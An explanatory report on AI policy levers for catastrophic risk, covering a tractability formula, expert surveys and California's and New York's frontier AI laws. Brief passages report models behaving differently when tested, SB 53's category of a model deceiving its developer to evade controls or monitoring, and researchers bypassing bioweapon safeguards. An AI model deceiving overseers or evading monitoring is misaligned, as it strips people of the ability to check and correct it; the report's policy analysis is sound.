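# Which AI Policy Levers Are Most Tractable for Reducing Catastrophic Risk

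## What a policy lever is and what makes one tractable

A policy lever is a legal or administrative tool that a government can use to change how companies build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI). Levers range from a law that makes developers publish their safety plans to a ban on selling advanced chips abroad. Officials, campaigners and people choosing a career have to decide which levers deserve effort. The quality they look for is usually called tractability, which means how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort would solve. A law that would change nothing has low tractability even if it is easy to pass, as does a sweeping law that no legislature will pass.

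Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death, damage on at least a national scale, or a lasting loss of human control.

### The risk, and who can act on it

Most discussion of catastrophic risk concerns misuse and loss of control. Misuse means using a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to break into computer systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based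 on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but that the abilities needed to do so were improving.

Legislators and researchers define "catastrophic" very differently. California's frontier AI law, which appears in AGORA's online collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), sets a fairly low threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, uses "catastrophic and existential risks" to mean consequences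 that are widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival. The difference matters when estimating what a law achieves, because a measure might prevent most incidents that kill sixty people and do nothing to prevent those that would kill millions.

The companies that matter most are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. California defines a frontier model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and sets the threshold at more than 10^26. Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are close behind. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the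 AI Index* (2026), a digest of Stanford University's yearly survey, the top American model led the top Chinese model by just 2.7% in March 2026, although the United States still produced more top-tier models. American law therefore reaches much of the frontier but not all of it.

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can write new rules, and federal agencies already have many powers. Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and others 60 days to develop a classified way of benchmarking models and a voluntary framework for access to them before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In California,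 the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of serious incidents. In the European Union, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

### What the levers act on

*Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes levers from pathways, which are the ways other people influence whoever holds a lever. For example, a campaigner who persuades BIS officials to use their lever has only a pathway.

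Governments can do a lot without passing new laws. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) ranks ten tools the US government already had by how likely it was to use them on AI for national security. Federal research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls came first, and all three were already in use. Visa rules came next, followed by secrecy orders on patent applications, voluntary screening of papers before publication, the Defense Production Act, antitrust enforcement and, last, the "born secret" doctrine, which treats all information about a technology as classified from the moment it exists. Most of these tools strengthen American industry or hold back a rival, and none requires developers to make their models safer.

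The ranking is no longer current, and its entry on the Defense Production Act shows how quickly such forecasts become outdated. The Act lets a president require private companies to supply goods and services for national defence. Fischer and colleagues thought it unlikely to be used on AI without a substantial rise in security concerns. In October 2023, President Biden invoked it in an order that made AI companies report to the government on their most powerful models. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

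*The Policy Playbook*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, has a longer list of 15 levers. Nine act directly: competition policy, controls on trade and investment, funding, immigration, infrastructure, procurement, "statutes, regulations, and standards", taxes and trade, and workforce development. The other six make those nine work better: international coalitions, place-based programmes, information sharing, convening, research and intelligence, and "portfolio management and bundling", which means spreading risk across several measures. The brief matches each direct lever to three goals (driving innovation, impeding adversaries, promoting safe deployment) and ties only five of the nine to safe deployment. Export controls are not among those five. They may still reduce catastrophic risk, but that claim needs a separate argument because it was not their purpose.

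For catastrophic risk it is more useful to sort levers by what they act on.

| Acts on | Typical tools | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | The developer still decides which risks to run |
| Conduct | Testing duties, security rules, technical standards | Developers outside the jurisdiction |
| Hardware | Export controls on chips, chip tracking, reports on large computing clusters | What people do with chips they already own |
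| Money | Liability, grants, taxes, government procurement | Harm too large for any company to pay for |
| Permission | Licences to train or release a model, power to block one | Models that anyone can already download |

Real laws can fall under more than one row. SB 53 mostly concerns information, but it also regulates conduct by requiring a large developer to comply with the safety plan it publishes. CSET distinguishes three kinds of conduct rule: those that name a feature (cars must have airbags), those that set a result (cars must reach a certain fuel efficiency), and those that make a company run a process, such as analysing its own hazards and planning around them. Inspectors can check the first two fairly easily, but someone in government has to know which feature or result to require. Under a process rule, such as SB 53's requirement for safety plans, the company's own experts work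 out the details, sometimes against the company's financial interest.

Hardware attracts attention because so few companies make it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, puts NVIDIA's share of the market for AI chip design at 80–95%. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use. A government can monitor so few firms, but at that point in the supply chain it cannot tell medical research from weapons development, so hardware controls can't target only the dangerous uses.

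Levers also differ in timing. Licences and pre-release tests try to prevent harm, incident reports respond to it, and liability does some of both, since the prospect of paying damages changes behaviour beforehand. The case for prevention is stronger when harm cannot be undone, but prevention requires legislators to foresee what will go wrong. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench a rule that does not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

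### From tractability to four questions

The term comes from a method for choosing among the world's problems. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, the good that one more person or dollar does is the product of three things. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Solvability, the guide's name for tractability, is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness reflects how little effort is going in already, because one more worker adds more to a group of ten than to a group of ten thousand. Written as ratios, the units in the middle cancel:

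(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar)

*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* illustrates the middle term, solvability, with rough figures. Doubling the resources might cut the damage by 10–100% where progress is easy, but by only another 1% where it is slow. A 10% chance of solving all of a problem scores the same as a sure 10% reduction. 80,000 Hours describes solvability as typically the hardest of the three terms to score, because it requires predicting the future rather than measuring something that exists. It also warns that a narrow, well-chosen problem tends to score misleadingly well against a broad one, and the same bias applies when comparing a specific reporting rule with regulation in general.

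When the choice is among levers, scale drops out, because every lever addresses the same risk. Neglectedness matters mainly to an individual weighing what one more person could add. That leaves tractability, which is too big to guess in one go but splits into parts that people can at least argue about separately:

expected risk reduction = adoption odds × chance that officials carry the measure out and companies obey it × share of the risk it then removes − any harm it does

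Dividing the result by the effort required, in money or years of work, makes it possible to compare levers. Assessing a measure involves four questions: whether a government can adopt it, whether anyone carries it out and obeys it, how much risk it removes on balance, and how long it lasts.

Adoption odds are the probability that a measure becomes binding, or that companies adopt it if it is voluntary, within a stated period. The Institute for Law & AI counted over 1,200 AI bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. That rate of about one in eight can serve as a starting estimate, but it covers bills on everything from deepfakes to rogue AI, and the estimate should probably be lower for a bill that threatens the largest companies.

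According to the Institute for Law & AI, whether a law works in practice depends on whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to enforce it, and whether the consequences deter violations. For deterrence, the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. Many governments look weak on these points. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in institutions than in verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

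An assessment of a lever should include its possible harms, because levers can backfire. Limits on chip sales may encourage the target country to build its own industry or find methods that need fewer chips. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency may be an unintended consequence of such limits. An unenforceable rule may also do harm by creating an illusion of oversight.

An executive decision may not last long. The Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, 2026 and lifted them on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Statutes are harder to undo, but they can become outdated while still in force, for instance if better training methods produce dangerous models below a compute threshold. A measure does the most good if it still works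 when the most dangerous models arrive, and nobody knows when that will be.

### Two imaginary laws

Suppose a legislature is considering a strict law that would let a regulator block dangerous models and a mild one that would make developers publish their safety plans. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Adoption odds | Carried out and obeyed | Share of risk removed | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
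| Strict law | 5% | 50% | 20% | 0.50% |
| Mild law | 80% | 70% | 1% | 0.56% |
| Strict law, adoption odds doubled | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1.00% |
| Mild law, share of risk doubled | 80% | 70% | 2% | 1.12% |

The mild law is sixteen times as likely to pass but comes out only slightly ahead, because it does so little once in force. That lead is unreliable, since few forecasters can tell a 5% chance in politics from a 10% chance, and at 10% the strict law is well ahead. If the mild law's effect is doubled instead, it leads by more than two to one. Effort also matters. If the strict law has a 10% chance but takes twice as much work, the mild law is ahead again, yielding 0.56% per unit of effort against the strict law's 0.50%.

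Harm also changes the comparison, because a law can do harm only if it passes. If either law, once adopted, would add back 0.1% of the risk, the expected harm is 0.08% for the mild law and 0.005% for the strict one. That leaves an expected net reduction in risk of 0.48% for the mild law and 0.495% for the strict one, which puts the strict law slightly ahead.

The totals also don't show where extra work would reduce risk most. If the mild law will probably pass anyway, most of its 0.56% reduction doesn't depend on further campaigning. Raising the odds of adoption by one percentage point removes an expected 0.10% of the risk for the strict law and 0.007% for the mild one, about a fourteenfold difference. The measure that is easiest to pass may therefore be a poor use of further effort, unless its odds are also much easier to raise.

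### Where the formula misleads

The factors can be multiplied only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. The chance of compliance must be estimated for a world where the law has passed, which may differ from the present one. If the strict law could pass only after a serious AI accident, officials would have public backing and companies would have more reason to cooperate. Compliance might then be 80%, not 50%, and the expected reduction 0.80%. Dependence in the opposite direction is probably more common. Companies fight a more demanding bill harder and gain more by evading it, so an amendment that raises the share of risk removed will often lower the odds of both adoption and compliance.

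The scores of separate levers also can't simply be added together, because levers affect one another. Export controls usually work poorly without allies, so their value depends on diplomacy, and CSET notes that they can also raise tensions in ways that hamper joint work on safety standards. Some levers help others. For example, a duty to publish safety plans puts a company's promises on record, which might later help someone suing it. The formula also leaves out how a mild law could make a strict one easier to pass, or could persuade legislators that they have dealt with the matter.

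The hardest thing to estimate is the share of risk removed, because nobody can measure it directly. The catastrophes have not happened, so researchers cannot compare how often they occur with and without a given law, as they can with car crashes and seat belt laws. Tests on the models are a weak substitute. Bengio and colleagues found that results before release do not reliably predict risk in use, and that models distinguishing a test from real deployment has become more common. Analysts therefore rely on expert ratings and on indirect signs, such as a company delaying a release or tightening its security because of a rule. These signs are good evidence that a lever had some effect, but they cannot show whether it removed 1% of the risk or 2%, a difference that doubles the mild law's score in the example above.

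## How experts rank the options

Several research groups have collected expert ratings of AI policy options. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published the closest thing to a ranking of levers. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to evaluate 11 categories of legal and policy measure.

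The RAND panel used the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, reads the others' anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the group, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements that come only from reading a question differently. The panel went through three rounds in January and February 2025.

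### What the RAND panel preferred

The experts considered most of the 11 categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, so even a high rank is not an endorsement. They ranked two categories highest as ways to get developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe: incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on actors lowest.

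Software companies already use disclosure incentives when they pay outsiders to report security flaws. In AI, the reward might go to a researcher who shows how to get past a model's safeguards against helping with a bioweapon. That researcher may be breaking the company's terms of service. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours to protect people who test in good faith, along with better-structured disclosure programmes. Such programmes should help most with flaws that outsiders can find in a released model, and much less with a model that a company uses only internally. Reporting a flaw also doesn't by itself oblige anyone to fix it.

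Neither of the favoured categories needs the federal government, which probably explains much of their appeal. The experts thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues conclude that progress may depend on states, companies and non-governmental groups. The low rank of mandatory audits may therefore reflect politics more than doubts about whether audits work. Experts give very different answers when asked about technical feasibility. In one such survey, at least 91% thought each listed measure was feasible, and 62–87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would be effective.

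By the last round, the RAND panel had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. The doubters may have had the better arguments, but the political situation was also changing. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, so anyone filling in a questionnaire that February had good reason to think new federal rules were less likely.

The ratings are now almost two years old. The experts gave them before California passed SB 53 and before the AI incidents and bills of 2026, and RAND published them more than a year later, in March 2026. Restrictions on particular actors, a type of measure near the bottom of the ranking, have since been tried briefly through export controls on two Anthropic models. The panel's forecast about comprehensive federal action runs to 2030 at the earliest, so it is too soon to score, though the attempt at a federal law on frontier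 AI is an early test.

### What 272 experts expect from mitigation

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger Delphi study in late 2025, with 272 experts from around the world. The study covered 24 risks rather than policy levers. For each risk, the experts split their probabilities across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, through late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms.

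The experts considered two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations carry on as they are, with no new AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks, according to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

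The panel put the chance of catastrophe from "competitive dynamics", meaning a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems, at 16.6% under business as usual. Its estimate with mitigations must be between 5% and 10%, so the panel in effect expected mitigation to remove roughly 40% to 70% of that risk. For dangerous capabilities, the estimate was 21.5% under business as usual and still above 10% with mitigations, a reduction of at most 53%. These would be large effects for measures that are supposed to be cost-effective.

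These estimates cover the combined effect of everything that governments and organisations might sensibly do. The scenario doesn't specify any particular law, so one expert may have assumed strict testing before release and another better training for the staff who use AI. The study therefore gives some reason to think that policy can reduce the risk, but no reason to choose one policy over another, such as export controls over incident reporting.

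Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The threshold for financial loss is fairly low, since Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. A 10% chance of "catastrophe" by this definition is therefore much less alarming than a 10% chance of a million deaths, although still very high. The thresholds may also differ in severity, since Saeri and colleagues note that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

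The risks also can't be added together. The researchers warn that the categories overlap and the probabilities are not independent, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so treating the 24 risks as independent would count some disasters twice. If each risk had a 5% chance after mitigation, that calculation would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%.

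The panel's answers on responsibility are more useful for choosing levers. The experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) most responsible for addressing the risks, and thought users and the public were most vulnerable to them. The MIT researchers infer that voluntary action is not enough, because a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage while the benefit goes to everyone. They call for rules and people to enforce them.

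This conflicts less than it seems to with the RAND results, in which voluntary standards came near the top. The RAND panel judged what is feasible in the United States as well as what is desirable, while the MIT researchers made an argument about what a risk of this size requires. The MIT panel did not rate enforcement against other options. Both groups could be right, in which case the measures most likely to be adopted are too weak for the risk.

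### Wanted but not expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a smaller European study, asked about desirability and probability separately. It used a policy Delphi, a version of the method that aims to bring out disagreements instead of settling them. The panel, surveyed in mid-2024, consisted of policymakers, academics, people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and a few people from industry. In one item, they rated on five-point scales how likely and how desirable it was that the EU would establish new ways for the public to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels.

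The experts thought the policies they most wanted, such as greater citizen participation, were less probable and less feasible. How to interpret this gap depends on why the odds are low. A little extra effort could raise a policy's chances if few people are working on it, but may achieve nothing if a large company or several national governments oppose it. Probability ratings alone can't distinguish these cases, although the written comments that Delphi studies collect sometimes can.

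The panel did reach a consensus that whether European AI regulation remains useful as the technology changes will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. This supports treating compliance as a separate question from adoption, and suggests that money for regulators' staff might do more good than another round of amendments. The experts were not thinking mainly about catastrophe, though. Several were more worried about near- and medium-term harms than about existential risk, and the threat to democratic societies they picked most often was concentration of power (55%), followed by disinformation (46%).

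### Earlier surveys

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts for the AI governance research organisation GovAI on 50 practices that leading AI companies might follow. Almost everyone (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it. This is compatible with the RAND panel's poor opinion of mandatory audits, because people can agree that companies should do something and still oppose a law that forces them to.

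In late 2022, Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, asked 229 people it considered knowledgeable about the field how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. It received 107 responses, reported in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023). Of the questions in these surveys, this one is the closest to a measure of tractability, because it concerns the value of extra effort rather than the general merits of a policy. The answers date from before the release of GPT-4, when few legislatures had considered a law on frontier models, so they are mainly of historical interest.

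| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Closest part of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 107, late 2022 | Funding for each of 53 goals | Risk reduction per unit of effort |
| GovAI | 51, in 2023 | Whether AI companies should follow each of 50 practices | Share of risk removed, very loosely |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 29, mid-2024 | Probability, desirability and importance of European policies | Adoption odds |
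| Romanosky and colleagues | 24, early 2025 | Desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of measure | Adoption odds |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272, late 2025 | Chance and severity of harm from 24 risks | Size of the risk, and the joint effect of all mitigations |

### Turning opinions into a ranking

To compare levers, a survey needs separate questions about effect, cost and political viability. "Desirable" is too broad a term, because an expert may call a law undesirable for being ineffective, costing too much or giving the government too much power. "Cost" can mean either what a measure costs companies and taxpayers once it is in force or the work needed to get it adopted. A campaigner choosing what to work on for a year cares a lot about the work needed, while a legislator may care only about the cost to companies and taxpayers.

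The questions also need to be about specific measures. "Mandatory audits" could mean a yearly check of a company's paperwork or a government inspector with full access to an unreleased model. If half of a panel imagines strict audits and the other half imagines light ones, the panel's average rating would combine opinions about two different policies.

| | Adoption odds | Share of risk removed | Expected reduction |
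|---|---|---|---|
| Experts imagining strict audits | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Experts imagining light audits | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Panel averages, multiplied | 32.5% | 11% | 3.6% |

The averages imply a reduction about three times as large as any expert expects, because they combine the political odds of the light version with part of the effect of the strict one. Researchers could avoid this by asking each expert about an actual bill with a deadline, multiplying that expert's estimates of its odds and effect, and only then averaging across experts. For example, they could ask how likely a particular bill is to become law by the end of 2028, and by what percentage it would cut the chance of an AI-enabled attack that kills a million people. Unlike vague answers, these could be checked later, and they would be no more uncertain, though many experts would dislike being so precise.

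Ranking is hard even when experts aren't asked for probabilities. Ojanen and colleagues asked for rankings in their first round, but respondents complained that the items were difficult and that many options seemed equally important. The second round used only rating scales and open questions.

The panels are also small. If RAND had drawn its 24 experts at random from a large population, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. In the European study, agreement above 70% counted as medium consensus and above 80% as high consensus. With 22 respondents, medium consensus required at least 16 people to agree and high consensus at least 18.

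The panels are not random samples either. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, of whom 29, about one in seven, took part in at least one round. Only 12 of the 22 first-round respondents returned for the second, when seven newcomers joined them. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, too few to represent the companies that the rules would bind. People who accept such invitations probably care more about AI policy than those who ignore them, and may be more hopeful about it.

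A bigger panel makes the average more precise but doesn't correct for how the experts were selected. Separate studies may also draw on the same circle of people. Elie Alhajjar wrote the RAND study with two others and also co-wrote the 272-expert study. The latter has many co-authors, and a good number of them served on its panel. If two panels overlap, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

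Political feasibility may be the question AI experts are least qualified to answer. Someone who understands how a model could help an attacker doesn't necessarily know which committee chair would block a bill. The European panel included five respondents from the European Commission and Parliament in each round. In the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology and the Future of Life Institute have surveyed national security practitioners about how decision-makers see AI (Verman and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*). Asking policy insiders should improve the estimates, though they also misjudge what their own institutions will do. The share of similar bills that passed in recent years is a useful check on both groups' estimates.

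### Polling or reasoning backwards

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more basic objection to the Rethink Priorities survey. In his view, useful goals come from reasoning backward from the desired outcome to what would bring it about, and a poll cannot replace that reasoning.

The order of the steps matters when, for example, the aim is to keep companies from releasing a model that can teach a novice to make a pandemic pathogen. Testers must first have access to the model, then get a result that the person in charge believes, and someone must then be able to stop the release. Testing and the power to block a release might each achieve little without the other. A survey that asks for a separate score for each could rank testing high and the power to block low, and a funder who followed that ranking would fund tests but not the power to act on the results.

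Reasoning backwards still depends on facts that no single person knows, such as whether tests can detect the dangerous ability or whether a court would uphold an order to stop the release. Experts can supply those facts, and they may point out a route that the planner missed. The Rethink Priorities survey also asked respondents for their "theory of victory", their overall plan for how humanity could manage advanced AI well, so it did not treat goals entirely in isolation. Different plans sometimes need the same early steps, so if people who disagree about the end goal all want better tests, that is a reason to work on tests.

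The objection still seems right that a poll can't assemble a plan, since averaging the answers of 107 people with different plans doesn't produce one. Surveys are better for checking particular steps of an argument, especially when the experts know something about those steps that the planner doesn't.

### Resilience

Experts also can't rank an option that a survey leaves out. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm when prevention fails. For example, a resilient hospital can keep treating patients during a cyberattack, and a resilient health system detects a new pathogen early and has protective equipment in stock. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a related case for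 resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national AI strategy.

Resilience appeals mainly because it works no matter who built the model. A software company that fixes a flaw protects its customers even from attacks that use the downloaded and foreign models that licences and testing duties miss. Resilience measures may also be easier to adopt, since AI companies have little reason to oppose a programme that pays for better disease surveillance. They are harder to carry out because the work falls to thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments, many short of money and technical staff, whereas a rule for frontier developers has to reach only a few companies.

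How much resilience can achieve depends partly on how fast AI's effects arrive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect that pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. If that led to a sudden jump in what attackers could do, a water company that replaces its control systems every fifteen years would not keep up. Resilience also offers little against a lasting loss of human control, because it assumes that society can recover.

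The surveys mostly didn't offer resilience as a distinct choice. The RAND study covered incentives for people to make a catastrophe less likely, which leaves little room for measures that limit the damage after one begins. GovAI's 50 practices were for AI companies. The pragmatic mitigations in the 272-expert study could include resilience, but the experts gave one estimate for the whole package. The same experts also rated 14 sectors on how exposed each is to AI and how badly it would suffer if something went wrong, which is closer to a question about resilience. Information, finance and national security came out as the most vulnerable. These ratings give a government some idea of where to start strengthening defences, but they don't show whether a million dollars spent there would reduce catastrophic risk more than the same amount spent on disclosure programmes.

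## State transparency laws: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act

California has tried twice to require the largest AI developers to write a safety plan and follow it. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later. Comparing the two bills shows fairly directly what had to be removed before the requirement could become law, and the AI incidents of 2026 have since tested the provisions that remained.

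### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 would have barred developers from training a model until they had the ability to shut it down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Developers would also have had to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, and to undergo a yearly outside audit, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would have made companies legally liable for harm their models caused. Newsom's veto message also mentions safeguards for the companies that supply the computing power, and a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the safeguards for developers mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

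OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, as did eight of California's members of Congress, which is unusual for a state bill. The eight members wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called those concerns science fiction. Critics said the shutdown duty was technically infeasible and would hold back open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

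Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also considered the requirements too stringent for companies in a global race. He later signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so the burden on companies probably mattered more to him than the argument about size.

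His worry about smaller models had some basis. In August 2026 Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told legislators that a model below the frontier had taken part in one of the company's security incidents (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026, hearing transcript).

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, a working group appointed to advise the state wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Developers would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government would check their claims. SB 53 closely follows the recommendation on developers' practices and disclosure.

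The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, distinguishes two groups. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute threshold, which also counts later fine-tuning. It must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as the intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also:

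- publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, when it releases a model;
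- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

The law leaves the content of these plans to the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of the July 2025 version that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. The same is true of the final text.

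Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury;
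- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

These definitions are so narrow that if a foreign intelligence service copied a company's most dangerous model, the company would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt. A report would be of little use by then, because nobody could undo the copying.

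The whistleblower rules forbid developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

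However, the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer on another team who reports a violation, but it may not protect one who reports a danger that breaks no rule, and this gap matters more because the rules are so loose.

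Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

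### What California gave up

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training and followed | Published and followed |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down fully | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | Developer describes its approach to outside assessment |
| Liability | For harm that models cause | Fines for breaking the law's own rules |
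| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing agencies receive reports and sue |
| Suppliers of computing power | Must have safeguards | Not covered |

The provisions that survived mostly require companies to have a policy and follow it. Provisions that would have let outsiders check the policy, or made the company pay if it failed, were dropped.

SB 53 changed before it passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed its weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. One amendment strengthened the bill by lowering the number of deaths that defines a catastrophe from more than 100 in the July 2025 version to more than 50. The July version also sent incident reports to the Attorney General and gave that office the power to make rules. The legislature sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead and removed the rulemaking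 power. Now the Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the legislature once a year, starting by January 1, 2027, and legislators have to pass another bill to adopt them. Because AI changes every few months, losing the rulemaking power may be one of the more damaging concessions.

### New York, Illinois and the odds for a state bill

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in December 2025. The Institute for Law & AI describes its requirements as largely similar to California's. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, or face civil penalties. Hochul's office said the New York law would differ by giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, creating an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and setting fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million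 for later ones. The announced start date for the amended law was January 1, 2027, so it has no track record yet.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, and groups it with California's and New York's laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These states don't control what happens elsewhere, but when a company publishes a safety framework to comply with California's law, people outside the state can read it too. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the California and New York laws were beginning to work as a de facto national standard.

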